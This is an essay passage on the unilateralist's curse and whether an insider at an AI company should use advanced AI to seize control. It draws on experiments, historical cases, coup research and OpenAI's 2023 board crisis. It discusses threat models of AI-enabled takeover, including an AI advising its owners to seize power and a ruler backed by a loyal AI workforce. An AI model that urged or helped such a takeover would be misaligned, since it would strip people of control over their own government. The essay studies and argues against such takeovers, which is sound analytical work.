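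The views of a handful of forum writers don't show how much opinion varies among the people who run AI labs. The writers may also disagree partly because they hold different values, which the model doesn't cover, or because they compare a single ruler with different alternatives. But an insider who feels sure that their rule would be good should at least be able to explain why people who have studied the question still disagree so widely.

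### Being right about the outcome and being entitled to act

The debate often conflates two questions: whether it would be good for one person or group to control advanced AI, and whether someone who thinks so may bring it about alone. Herd comes close to conflating them in a comment below the debate. He predicts that good people who hesitate to take over will drop their moral objections once their AI tells them that refusing would probably lead to something much worse. He calls this sensible, provided the AI is smart enough to judge such a question reliably.

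Even if Herd is right about most rulers, it doesn't follow that an insider should seize control. His estimate compares a single ruler with a world in which very many people have dangerous AI, but an insider who overthrows a lawful government should be compared with that government. The result also depends on how the ruler takes power. An attempt can start a war or make rivals race, and, as Critch says of pivotal acts, the preparations do damage even if the act never happens. Finally, being correct about what would benefit others doesn't give someone the right to impose it on them, just as a doctor who correctly believes that an operation would help a patient still needs the patient's consent.

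Critch rejects permanent rule by a few but accepts drastic action in an emergency. He argues that humanity should develop tools to destroy AI hardware quickly, for use against an escaped AI or a nation building one recklessly, but that AI labs should not be the ones planning to build these tools.

Some defenders of pivotal acts agree that a small group has no right to decide humanity's future. They think the group should end the immediate danger and then hand the larger decisions to some fair process, without making its own moral opinions permanent. This aim is much more modest than permanent rule, and it answers part of the objection. But the group alone would decide when the danger was over and which process was fair, and nobody could make it give up its power on time.

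Several people in these debates expect the AI itself to tell its owners what to do. The essay *Winning arms races* calls this an unserious answer to what the winner of an AI race would do next, because the AI may only be able to suggest plans that the winner is unwilling to carry out. A comment on *Pivotal acts means something specific* objects to searching for a single decisive step at all, because the search encourages people to think of heroic actions, which are mostly not how complex systems become safer.

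Another of Critch's readers invented the example that makes the strongest case for acting alone. A lab's aligned AI reports that a second project is one day behind and has failed to align its own system. The lab would have no time to persuade a government, and few people would tell it to let everyone die for the sake of procedure. The example is persuasive because it stipulates that the report is true. A real lab would have only its own AI's report to rely on, and a lab that had misjudged its AI could receive the same report and feel just as certain.

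## Experiments on whether people correct for the curse

People who have never heard of the unilateralist's curse might correct for it by instinct. For example, a scientist may sense that if publishing a dangerous result were a good idea, a colleague would probably have done it already. If most people reason this way, the basic model overstates the danger, because it assumes they don't. Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could manage the full calculation, but they based this on the general limits of human reasoning, and experiments are better evidence.

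Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, ran eight experiments with 1,518 people and three supplementary studies with another 847. (This is Joshua Lewis of New York University, not the Lewis who wrote about biotechnology hazards.) Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. In each scenario and game, any one of several people could make a risky event happen. These people shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it.

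People with identical goals will act too often only if they misjudge their own evidence or fail to allow for what the others know. In Weitzman's model of climate cooling, by contrast, nations differ in how much cooling they want, so the one that wants the most can cool the planet too much without being wrong about any fact.

Lewis and his co-authors found two opposing tendencies. People often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than holding back, even though others might know more. Like naive actors, they therefore acted too often. But people also disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, and this sometimes stopped them from taking a step that looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, except when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high. In those cases, the fear of sole responsibility reduced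 the excess of action.

An insider at an AI company would be in much the same position, with few others able to act and very high stakes. One of the games helps to show what kind of caution the exception involves, and so whether it is reassuring.

### A game with two boxes

Kunal Baldava's simulation *Unilateralist* (2025), made for a course at the Santa Fe Institute, recreates the game from the fifth experiment, using formulas that approximate the participants' choices. A reward is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens box B if at least one player chooses it, and otherwise opens box A. Each player privately receives a signal that points to one box. The signal's strength, between 51 and 100 per cent, is the probability that it is right. Each player commits to a threshold beforehand and chooses B only if the signal points to B with at least that strength.

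A naive actor would set the threshold at 51 and follow every signal that favoured B. In Baldava's approximation, the average participant set it at about 76 when the reward was one cent, so people were much more careful than naive actors. However, they barely adjusted for the number of other players. In the approximation, each extra player raises their threshold by only 0.025 percentage points, while the best threshold rises from about 75 with three players to about 90 with ten.

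To see why the number matters so much, suppose that everyone uses a threshold of 76. If the reward is in box B, each player chooses B 44 per cent of the time. If it is in A, each player wrongly chooses B 6 per cent of the time. Now take a player whose signal points to B with a strength of exactly 76 per cent. On that evidence alone, the odds in favour of B are 0.76 / 0.24, or about 3.2 to 1. But the choice matters only if all the others hold back, and a player holds back 56 per cent of the time if B is right and 94 per cent of the time if A is. In a group of N players, the odds in the decisive case are therefore

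(0.76 / 0.24) × (0.56 / 0.94)^(N − 1).

With three players, there is a 53 per cent chance that B is right, so choosing B is still just worthwhile. With ten players, the chance is only 3 per cent, so using the same threshold would be reckless, even though each player's evidence is as good as before.

The table shows how often groups of different sizes would open the right box.

| Players | Everyone follows any signal for B | Everyone uses a threshold of 76 | Everyone uses the best threshold | Best threshold |
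|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70.8% | 82.7% | 82.8% | 75 |
| 5 | 62.2% | 83.9% | 86.0% | 82 |
| 10 | 53.0% | 76.8% | 90.0% | 90 |
| 30 | 50.0% | 57.8% | 94.8% | 96 |

A single player who followed every signal in either direction would open the right box 75.5 per cent of the time. Ten players with a threshold of 76 do barely better, and thirty do much worse. When the reward is in box A, the group of ten wrongly opens box B 46 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent at the best threshold.

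Larger groups could do very well in this game. If the reward is in box B, at least one of thirty players will probably have a nearly conclusive signal, so the others can hold back unless theirs is as strong. Large groups therefore have an easier task here than the fifteen scientists in the earlier example, whose signals were all equally weak. An insider considering a seizure of control is probably more like the scientists, since nobody has near-certain evidence about how their own rule would turn out.

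With three players, the typical threshold was almost exactly right. That may be luck, because people who picked numbers more or less at random from the 51 to 100 scale would also average about 75.5. They can't all have been guessing, since they set higher thresholds when the reward was larger, but the result is still weak evidence that they had worked out how cautious a group of three should be.

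Players also differed widely around the average, and under the curse the least cautious player matters most. Baldava gives a standard deviation of 13.5 points for the thresholds. The least cautious of ten players would then have a threshold in the mid-fifties, and the group would wrongly open box B about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent if all ten used exactly 76. If instead nine of the ten learned the right lesson and set their thresholds at 90, but the tenth followed every signal for B, the group would still wrongly open B 32 per cent of the time. That is three times as often as if all ten had set their thresholds at 90. Teaching people about the curse therefore helps, but one person who missed the lesson can undo much of the benefit.

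According to Baldava, one of the main remedies that Lewis and colleagues suggest is to limit the number of people who can act. This helps up to a point. If only four of the ten players could choose B, and they kept their threshold of 76, the group would open the right box 84 per cent of the time instead of 77. If only one could, the figure would fall to 69 per cent, because a lone player with that threshold is far too cautious. At an AI company, giving fewer people access to the most powerful systems would similarly remove some potential mistakes, but it would also give those who kept their access more exclusive control, which is one of the dangers Forethought identified.

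### Reluctance to take the blame alone

Baldava's formula gives an average threshold of about 80 for a one-dollar reward, about four points higher than for a one-cent reward. A player who cares only about finding the reward has no reason to raise the threshold, because a larger reward increases the loss from wrongly choosing B and the loss from wrongly staying with A by the same amount. The extra caution must have another source, plausibly the fear of sole responsibility that Lewis's team describes.

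The two kinds of caution lead to different behaviour. Someone who reasons from the decisive case becomes more careful as the group grows, and in this game ignores the size of the prize. Someone who fears blame becomes more careful as the prize grows, but has no particular reason to be more careful in a larger group and might even be less careful, since somebody else is more likely to choose B too and share the blame. The thresholds in Baldava's reconstruction change with the prize but barely with the number of players, which looks much more like fear of blame.

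Caution that comes from fear of blame can still do good. Among ten players, raising the threshold to 80 cuts the chance of wrongly opening B from 46 to 35 per cent and raises the chance that the group opens the right box from 77 to 82 per cent. Such caution helps least in the smallest groups, which have little excess opening of B to correct. Among three players, the same threshold cuts the chance of wrongly opening B from 17 to 12 per cent but raises the chance of missing a reward in B from 18 to 24 per cent, so the group does slightly worse overall.

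This assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. If wrongly opening B were at least 35 per cent worse than missing the reward there, the higher threshold would be an improvement even for three players. Most people would say that a harmful seizure of power is worse than missing the chance for a good one, though an insider who expects a catastrophe without a takeover would disagree. On the majority's view, an insider's fear of blame is useful.

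Bostrom and colleagues accept that if people are already too reluctant to act alone, the principle of conformity would make matters worse. They suggest that scholars in past centuries may have been so deferential to authority that the curse did some good by prompting a few of them to dissent. Science now rewards originality, so they suspect that this reluctance has weakened. The experiments suggest that it still exists but usually isn't strong enough to cancel the excess of action. Where it is strong, adding a full correction for the curse would count the same risk twice. For instance, the three players who had already raised their thresholds to 80 for a dollar would lose more if they added a few points to allow for one another's restraint.

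Fear of blame may not restrain an insider as it restrained the participants, for several reasons. The first is that an insider may have accomplices. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people feel less responsible for an outcome when they act as part of a group, and that they tend to claim credit for the group's successes and avoid responsibility for its failures. Needing accomplices protects against a takeover because more people have to agree to it. But each of them also bears a smaller share of the blame, so a group could be more willing to attempt a takeover than any of its members would be alone.

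Blame also requires someone who can assign it. A doctor who makes a reckless decision may face a court or a medical board. An insider who tried to seize control and failed could expect a trial, but one who succeeded would control the courts and might control the newspapers. The prospect of regret might still strongly deter a sincere person, but only if that person could later recognise the result as bad. The flattery that surrounds rulers makes this less likely.

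Most importantly, an insider may feel as responsible for holding back as for acting. In the game, box A is what happens if nobody does anything, and no single player seems to have caused it. But the head of an AI company who believes that a rival is about to cause a disaster, and that nobody else can prevent it, may see doing nothing as a choice they would have to answer for. The dislike of sole responsibility could then push them towards acting. Many arguments for a pivotal act present the situation this way, with one lab as the last chance to save everybody.

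### Jurors and oil companies

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* is more hopeful about human reasoning and suggests that many people, or at least some firms, behave rationally by default. The post relies on two studies. In the first, the mock-jury experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000) mentioned earlier, the theory predicted individual votes fairly well but the verdicts of whole juries less well.

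Both findings can be true because small differences in individual behaviour add up when one vote can decide the outcome. If each of the fifteen scientists published on 25 per cent of favourable signals instead of the equilibrium 15 per cent, an observer might say that they were roughly following the theory, but the harmful publication would happen 62 per cent of the time instead of 43 per cent.

The jurors who voted against their own evidence may also have had a simpler motive. Under a unanimity rule, a juror who votes to acquit may be the only one who does, and so be solely responsible for the verdict. Someone who merely dislikes that position will sometimes vote to convict against their own evidence, as a sophisticated reasoner would. In this spoiler case, fear of standing alone and correct reasoning lead to the same vote, so it is hard to tell from the votes which one produced them. The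 two-box game separates the two explanations better because it varies both the prize and the number of players.

The second study, by Hendricks and colleagues (2003), examined the winner's curse in federal auctions. The post describes the bidding firms' behaviour as impressively rational, a more favourable finding than those in Thaler's survey, which covered oil leases and jars of coins. People can evidently correct for the winner's curse, at least in settings where they can learn to do so.

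A firm that wins an oil tract at auction eventually drills it and finds out how much oil was there. If its estimates keep turning out too high for the tracts it wins, it can lower its bids even if nobody at the firm understands why the estimates were too high. Somebody who seizes control of a country would have at most one attempt to learn from, and would stay in power even if it proved a mistake. The good record of experienced bidders is therefore weak evidence of how well an insider would judge a first and only decision.

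### Treating other people's behaviour as fixed

Reasoning from the decisive case requires thinking about how other people's behaviour depends on the circumstances. An experiment on voting suggests why this is hard even in very simple situations. In *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2017) asked students at elite universities to choose between two games. The first was a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The second added a tax on both actions, with a heavier tax on defecting.

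Some invented payoffs show the difference. Without the tax, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with −1, so both defect and get 0. Suppose the tax costs a cooperator 1 and a defector 3. It lowers the payoffs for every combination of choices, but it also makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does, so both cooperate and get 2 each instead of 0.

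A majority of the students voted for the untaxed game, although those who played the taxed game cooperated more and earned more. The result was the same whichever game they had played first, and whether a majority or one randomly chosen student made the decision. When asked how they expected others to play, the students underestimated how much the tax would change other people's behaviour, and those who underestimated it most tended to vote for the untaxed game. To test whether these beliefs caused the votes, the researchers randomly shifted what some students expected others to do. The more cooperation students expected the tax to produce, the less likely they were to vote against it.

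Nearly a third of the students also failed to foresee how the tax would change their own behaviour. Dal Bó and colleagues relate their work to research by Esponda and Vespa (2014), among others, on voters who fail to draw the right conclusions from how other people vote. That error is even closer to the curse, because an actor who makes it will overlook what the others' decision not to act implies.

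An insider planning a takeover has to make predictions of the kind the students got wrong. Employees may respond to a takeover by leaving or resisting, rival companies by rushing to build their own systems, and foreign governments by preparing for war. An insider who underestimates these reactions, for example by assuming that everyone will go on behaving much as they do now, will overestimate the value of the takeover. If the students' mistake is typical, most insiders would err in the same direction, so averaging their estimates wouldn't remove the error.

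The experiment is also relevant to rules that would restrain everyone who might act alone. Such a rule plainly takes an option away from each of them, but its benefit comes from changing what the others do. People who treat the others' behaviour as fixed will notice the lost option and miss the benefit, as the students did with the tax. An AI company leader might therefore reject a mutual restriction that would make them safer. When students could vote repeatedly, support for the untaxed game fell as they became familiar with the alternative, which suggests trying out restrictions on a small scale before anyone depends on them in a crisis.

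### From laboratory players to a company leader

A player choosing between boxes for a dollar has little reason to think hard. A company leader considering a seizure of power might think about it for months and ask for advice, which could lead to a better decision. The scenario studies of professionals partly address this concern, because doctors, judges and AI researchers are used to making or informing serious decisions. But nobody would suffer if their answers in the studies were wrong. People may also describe themselves as more careful, or more daring, than they would be in practice.

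In other ways the game was easier than the insider's decision. The players knew how many others could act and exactly how reliable their own signals were. They also chose their thresholds before seeing their evidence, so they couldn't lower them to suit a conclusion they already liked. They had no personal ambition to confuse with the common good. If people hardly respond to the number of other actors when they know it, an insider who has to guess it probably won't respond much better.

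Company leaders aren't a random sample of humanity. People who found ambitious companies may be less afraid of sole responsibility than most, or years of answering to boards and investors may have made them more sensitive to it. These differences matter more than the average, since one unusually bold person is enough to trigger the action. An experiment could measure them by giving the game to founders and senior executives and comparing their lowest thresholds with those of the public.

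Laboratory experiments can show that people use the wrong rule, but they can't show how often a leader would attempt a takeover. That depends on opportunity, loyalty, law and courage, which the experiments with boxes don't test. They do undermine the common reassurance that being careful is enough. Participants who demanded 76 per cent confidence were careful by everyday standards, but in a group of ten they were still far too quick to act. A leader who has thought hard and waited for strong evidence may have made the same mistake without realising it.

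## What the history of acting alone shows

Both sides of the argument over the unilateralist's curse appeal to history. But a bold step that ended badly supports the model only if several people could have taken it, most of them held back because they thought it harmful, and the person who acted was trying to serve the common good. Few of the usual examples meet all these conditions.

### Austin's rabbits

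Bostrom and colleagues treat the spread of rabbits in Australia as one of their clearest cases of harm. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, had rabbits sent from England to his estate in Victoria, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. According to the paper, Australia had virtually no wild rabbits at the time, though many people could have introduced them. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

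Later genetic work confirms that Austin's consignment of 24 rabbits started the invasion. In *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) sequenced DNA from 187 rabbits, 62 of them from mainland Australia. Of those 62, 57 belonged to one closely related group. Their genetic diversity fell with distance from Austin's estate, and their rare gene variants matched those of rabbits in south-west England, where his family had caught the animals. But historical records also list more than 90 earlier importations, and people reported releasing rabbits into the wild in at least 30 per cent of them. Those rabbits were mostly domestic, and they either died out or stayed where they were.

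Other people had already released rabbits more than two dozen times with little damage, so Austin would have felt reassured if he had asked what his neighbours' behaviour implied. The initiative also differed depending on who took it. Alves and his co-authors think Austin's rabbits spread because they had wild ancestry and coped better with the country, though farmers had also helped by clearing land for pasture and killing predators. Austin also seems to have wanted something to hunt, which is a private benefit.

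The case illustrates a different danger, which arises when many people repeat an act that is usually harmless. If each release had an independent 3 per cent chance of starting an invasion, everyone involved could have said correctly that their own rabbits would probably do no harm, but 28 releases would have had a 57 per cent chance of starting at least one invasion.

### Weapons and viruses

The magazine *The Progressive* is a better match, because its staff did act for public reasons. In the late 1970s only a few governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and none had revealed it. The staff believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons and so prolonged the Cold War. They worked out the mechanism and published it, accepting that this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the bomb.

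The governments' silence was weak evidence that publication would be harmful, since each had a national interest in keeping its rivals ignorant. More people were also able to publish the design than it seemed, since anyone who could piece it together could do so. The American government went to court to stop the magazine but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication did more harm than good.

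Bostrom and colleagues say the same of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He correctly guessed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. At first he decided to tell nobody, and others may have done the same. When war broke out he changed his mind, because Germany was probably working on a bomb, and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues write that this set off the British bomb project. That may give him too much credit, since historians usually trace the project to a memorandum that the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in 1940.

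Rotblat's reasoning is close to that of an insider who fears a rival. He helped build the bomb because he had come to fear what would happen if Britain had none, though he thought no better of the weapon itself. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Both errors had made helping to build it look better than it was. By the time he left, he could not take back what he had told people.

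In 2018 a Canadian team published a paper on how it had built the horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. The team hoped to develop a safer vaccine, but horsepox is a relative of smallpox, and the same methods might help somebody recreate smallpox. Gregory Lewis, who writes on biotechnology hazards, asked that year whether this was a case of the curse. It has most of the features of one, since the researchers meant to benefit the public, other laboratories had the necessary skills, and nobody can withdraw a published method. But there is no proof that other laboratories held back because they feared the consequences. Some may have found the project dull or lacked the money. Scientific publishing adds to the problem, because researchers can send a rejected paper to another journal, so the most permissive journal decides whether the work is published. So far, nobody is known to have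 used the work to do harm.

### Dissenters who were right

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the objection that much progress came from people who defied the majority. They write that "it is not at all clear" that following the principle of conformity would have helped in the past.

In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history showing how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the people with clearance to read the documents presumably thought that leaking them would do no good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have had to keep quiet.

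One critic of the principle also cites Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. Bostrom and colleagues had also conceded, in an earlier version of their paper, that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church and stop arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun.

These people deserve their reputations, but most of them were not in the situation the model describes. Schindler, a German industrialist, protected Jewish workers from murder, and Tubman led people out of slavery. Their opponents were not neutral judges of the common good who had reached a different estimate. Each rescue also saved particular people without settling the matter for everyone, since others were still free to save more. Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna in the 1840s, showed that fewer mothers died if doctors washed their hands. He could not impose handwashing on other hospitals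 and, like Galileo, had to persuade people. The hospitals could have tried it and stopped if it failed.

Petrov's case comes closest to supporting acting alone, but it is a good argument for requiring more than one person's agreement before an irreversible step. As a Soviet officer on duty in 1983, he judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was false and reported a malfunction. The irreversible step would have been a nuclear launch, and Petrov was one of several people whose mistakes could have contributed to it.

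Ellsberg's case fits the unilateralist's curse better than the others, but his colleagues' silence is hard to interpret. They would have risked prison and their careers by leaking the Pentagon Papers, and many had helped make the policies that the papers exposed. If a colleague kept quiet for these reasons, his silence doesn't show whether he thought a leak would be good for the country.

### Whether people already conform too much

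The same critic thinks the curse may be useful, because so much else discourages people from acting alone. People tend to go along with a group even when they can see it is wrong, and they are loyal to friends and colleagues. Dissenters lose funding and promotions, and in some places their freedom or their lives. Better ways of doing things are also hard to find. The critic argues that a general rule against acting alone would therefore slow progress everywhere, and that people who want to stop a particular act should show what harm it would do.

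The model supports this if the existing pressure is strong enough. Fear and custom have the same effect as the bias towards caution described earlier. If they lower each of five people's estimates by 1, the chance that somebody takes a harmful initiative worth −1 is only 11 per cent, and the five still rarely miss a good one. If all five also raised their thresholds by 1.1, the best adjustment when there is no such pressure, their chance of missing a good initiative worth +1 would rise to 48 per cent.

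Bostrom and colleagues have three replies. The first is that successes may be easier to remember than failures, perhaps because they were fewer but more extreme. This weakens any argument that relies on counting famous cases. But it doesn't show that acting alone did harm overall, since a few enormous successes could outweigh many small failures.

They also suggest widening the group of voters. Many Americans outside the government might have voted for Ellsberg to release the papers. That would give the answer most people want, but somebody who already knows which answer they want can choose the voters to suit it, so the choice needs an independent reason. Ellsberg had one, since citizens of a democracy have a claim to know why their government is fighting a war.

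"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" ends its replies by extending its remark about over-deferential scholars. The curse could be real even if acting alone has been good for humanity so far, because the curse may have offset too much timidity. This is logically sound, but it concedes much of the critic's point. Whether someone should correct for the curse then depends on how strong other pressures, such as timidity, are in their field.

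The critic makes an exception for fields such as weapons technology, where people already understand the dangers, but thinks that well-meaning individuals are at most a minor part of the problem there. *The Progressive* and the horsepox team give reason to doubt this, since both published dangerous knowledge to serve the common good. One reader of the critic's essay proposed that people think for themselves but act jointly, which would have left Galileo and Semmelweis free to argue.

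### Coups that promise a rescue

None of these dissenters tried to govern anyone. The nearest historical parallel to an insider seizing control is a coup. Powell and Thyne (2011), whose list of coups in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* is used in many later studies, define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the sitting executive. Like the insider's plan, a coup is carried out by a few people with privileged access, and the plotters often say they are saving the country.

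In a promissory coup, the plotters present their action as a defence of democracy and promise to restore it. Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) describes these coups as increasing since the Cold War, while open-ended ones have declined. Its supplemental material lists 13 coups against democracies between 1990 and 2014 and classes 11 of them as promissory. One of the 11 brought Yahya Jammeh to power in Gambia in 1994. He was still president in 2016, when he lost an election and refused to leave. He went into exile only after neighbouring states sent in troops.

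Promissory coups, whose leaders promise to restore democracy, rarely lead to it, according to Bermeo's findings as summarized in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021). Some of the plotters were no doubt lying from the start, and the category includes them along with the sincere ones. A sincere insider could therefore object that this record is mostly about people unlike them. But outsiders can't tell which insiders are sincere, so they have little reason to accept an insider's promise.

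Coups against dictators are easier to defend as rescues. Thyne and Powell, in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?*, point out that the vast majority of coups happen outside democracies, and argue that a coup can lead to democracy. A new ruler may need an election to gain legitimacy, and may also need aid from countries that demand an election. In Niger in 2010, soldiers arrested a president who had dissolved the national assembly and extended his term. They held free elections the following year, and a former opposition leader won.

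Niger's experience has become less unusual but is still not typical. Between 1950 and 1989, 14 per cent of successful coups against dictatorships led to democracy within two years, compared with 40 per cent from 1990 to 2015. In both periods the most common result was a new dictatorship, which followed 56 per cent of the earlier coups and 50 per cent of the later ones. The rest only replaced the leader. Predictive Heuristics' *Good coup, bad coup* (2015) covers 227 successful coups of all kinds and reports that in 41 per cent of cases the country was in the same broad category two years later, on a scale from autocracy to full democracy.

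These percentages can't show what a coup causes, because a dictatorship that suffers one may have been about to change anyway. The study that produced the figures for dictatorships therefore examined 285 such regimes and compared the years just after a coup with the same regime's other years. Coups clearly made a new dictatorship more likely but had no statistically significant effect on the chance of democracy.

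The political scientist Michael Miller objected that this method left out regimes so short that every year of their existence fell within two years of a coup, since they had no other years to serve as a comparison. There were 16 such regimes after 1990, and half became democracies. If one compares different periods in the same country instead, coups since 1990 are associated with a move to democracy. The original researchers replied that they had already reported this result in an appendix. They added that several of the 16 regimes existed only because a coup had overthrown a democracy, and that it would be odd to credit coups with repairing damage done by another coup.

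Much of the dispute depends on the four remaining cases, in Egypt, Guinea-Bissau, Haiti and Niger. With so few cases, a handful of new coups could change the answer. But both methods indicate that coups make a new dictatorship more likely, both before and after 1990.

In *Research Interests*, Miller summarises his 2021 book, which finds that more than nine in ten transitions to democracy since 1800 came either after a violent shock, such as a coup or a war, or under an established ruling party that allowed elections and later won power back under democracy. The finding shows that upheaval often precedes democracy, but not that upheaval usually leads to it, because the figure leaves out upheavals that no transition followed.

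Coups can also increase violence against ordinary people. When a coup replaced one dictatorship with another, repression was higher in the year after than in the year before. Guinea's 2008 coup, which some citizens welcomed at first, led within a year to the killing of more than 150 protesters. Of 49 coup attempts against dictatorships between 1990 and 2014, only one was followed by a fall in killings of civilians by the state or its supporters. Many of the others, including all seven that led to democracy, had no such killings before or after.

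### Who carries out the coup, and who is watching

Coups vary widely in their results, and newer research tries to explain why. Albrecht and colleagues sorted 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 by who led them. Officers in the political elite succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and officers outside it 29 per cent. In dictatorships, coups by outsiders roughly doubled the likelihood of a transition to democracy, while coups by members of the elite had no significant effect on it. Coups by outsiders also made a new dictatorship about seven times as likely, and coups by the elite made one more than ten times as likely.

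The contrast over democracy is less firm than it sounds. In the statistical model, the estimated effect is 0.80 for outsiders and 0.50 for the elite, each with a standard error of more than 0.3. Only the first is statistically significant, but the gap between them is small compared with the uncertainty. Albrecht and colleagues did find the same pattern when they reran several earlier studies. It also isn't obvious which group an AI company's leader would resemble, since such a person might have no place in government but would already control the means of taking it over.

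Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, found that coups tended to lead towards democracy where large non-violent protest movements had been active, and that successful coups without such movements led towards autocracy. They used data on countries from 1950 to 2019, scored from −10 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy. In the year of a coup attempt and the two years after it, a country's score changed 25 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent otherwise, and increases and decreases were about equally likely.

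Over about four years, a successful coup with no mass movement lowered the predicted score by around 2 points. The largest predicted gain, around 6 points, came when a mass movement coincided with a failed coup. Dahl and Gleditsch caution that the difference between failed and successful coups with mass movements is not statistically significant. Still, the plotters' success clearly did not produce the gain. In Portugal in 1974, the officers who overthrew the dictatorship wanted to end its colonial wars and did not initially aim for democracy. Huge crowds celebrated the coup, and later demonstrations strengthened the moderates within the army.

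Even the coups that turned out well are poor support for an AI-enabled takeover, because they did so largely when the new rulers were weak. Those rulers needed foreign money, public approval or the obedience of soldiers who might refuse to shoot. Fewer than half of all coup leaders last two years in power, and fewer than a quarter last six. A ruler with a loyal AI workforce might not need foreign money, public approval or soldiers, and so would not face the pressures that turned some coups towards democracy and could stay in power indefinitely.

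The comparison with coups has limits. The most favourable figures all concern coups against dictators, and an insider in a democracy would have no dictator to remove. These studies also judge coups by their effects on democracy and repression, while an insider who expects AI to kill everyone would be trying to prevent something that no coup leader has faced. The record of past coups can't show whether that insider would succeed, but it does give reason to doubt the usual promise to return power once the danger has passed.

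### People who held back

All this evidence has the same gap, because people who could have acted but decided against it rarely leave a record. The lists of coups include failed attempts, but not officers who considered a coup and chose not to try. Nobody knows how many people with Ellsberg's clearance thought about leaking the same documents, or how many research groups considered making horsepox.

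History can't test the curse directly without a record of the people who could have acted but didn't. The model predicts that an act becomes more likely as more people are able to take it, and that those who act will have had unusually high estimates of its value. Checking this would require knowing everyone who had the opportunity and what each of them believed the act would do. Records of the outcome aren't enough, because a person with an ordinary estimate can also be wrong.

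The missing cases could favour either side. Some people who held back prevented disasters, while others kept secrets that the public badly needed to know. Because nothing happened, nobody thanked the first group or blamed the second. The earlier rabbit releases show that a fuller record can change a case completely.

### Letting others decide and deciding for them

Even a complete record would not settle which cases to compare. Ellsberg and a coup leader both act without their colleagues' agreement, and in both cases the most convinced person can decide for the group. But the two acts differ in how far other people can correct a mistake. After Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, newspapers decided whether to print them, courts decided whether to allow it, and voters decided what to make of them. Readers could still have concluded that the war was justified. A person who seizes control takes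 later decisions away from the people affected, including the decision to reverse the takeover.

The good record of dissenters is weak support for an insider taking power. Most of the famous ones widened the group that could judge a question or freed people from somebody else's control, and taking power does the opposite.

Exposing a secret can be dangerous, though, if it gives more people the power to act alone. The Pentagon Papers informed citizens, who decide things together by argument and voting, but the design of a hydrogen bomb or the recipe for a virus also enables individuals to act without anyone else's agreement. In the basic model, if publication raises the number of people able to take a harmful step worth −1 from five to twenty, the chance that somebody takes it rises from 58 to 97 per cent. A leak that informs the public about a danger is much easier to defend than one that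 tells the public how to create it, even if the same document could do both.

A coup against a dictator can also eventually give more people a say, as in Niger and Portugal. At first, though, it leaves the decision to fewer people, and the outcome depends on whether they give it back. In Portugal, crowds and rival officers could press them to do so. An insider who plans a temporary takeover would have to leave someone else strong enough to enforce the promise to give power back, and anyone that strong could also stop the takeover from achieving its purpose.

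## Evidence from AI companies and their checks on a lone decision-maker

As far as outsiders know, nobody at an AI company has tried to seize control of a state. But AI companies have had serious fights over who should run them, which give some idea of what happens when a few people at the top act without the others' agreement. The best-documented one took place at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in November 2023.

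### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board then had six members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company's president, Greg Brockman. On 17 November the other four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outside directors: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. In the announcement that OpenAI (2023) published that day, they wrote that they had concluded after a deliberative review that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

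More details came out when Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left in 2018, sued the company. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner traced the decision to a conversation in which Sutskever confided his worries about Altman. She cited concerns about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest.

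Sutskever testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until, after several departures, the board's majority was not obviously friendly to Altman. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo and sent it only to them, in a form that would disappear. He believed Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

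Altman was back after five days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Most of the staff had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered them jobs. Sutskever, who hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way, signed a letter calling for Altman's return because he feared that the company would otherwise collapse. Fortune (2024) reports that D'Angelo was the only one of the four who stayed on the new board.

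### Four votes and one source

The old board's removal of Altman was legally a group decision. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents for a committee of the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The board had six members, so a majority was four. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote for the removal, so it needed the votes of all four other members, and any one of them could have blocked it.

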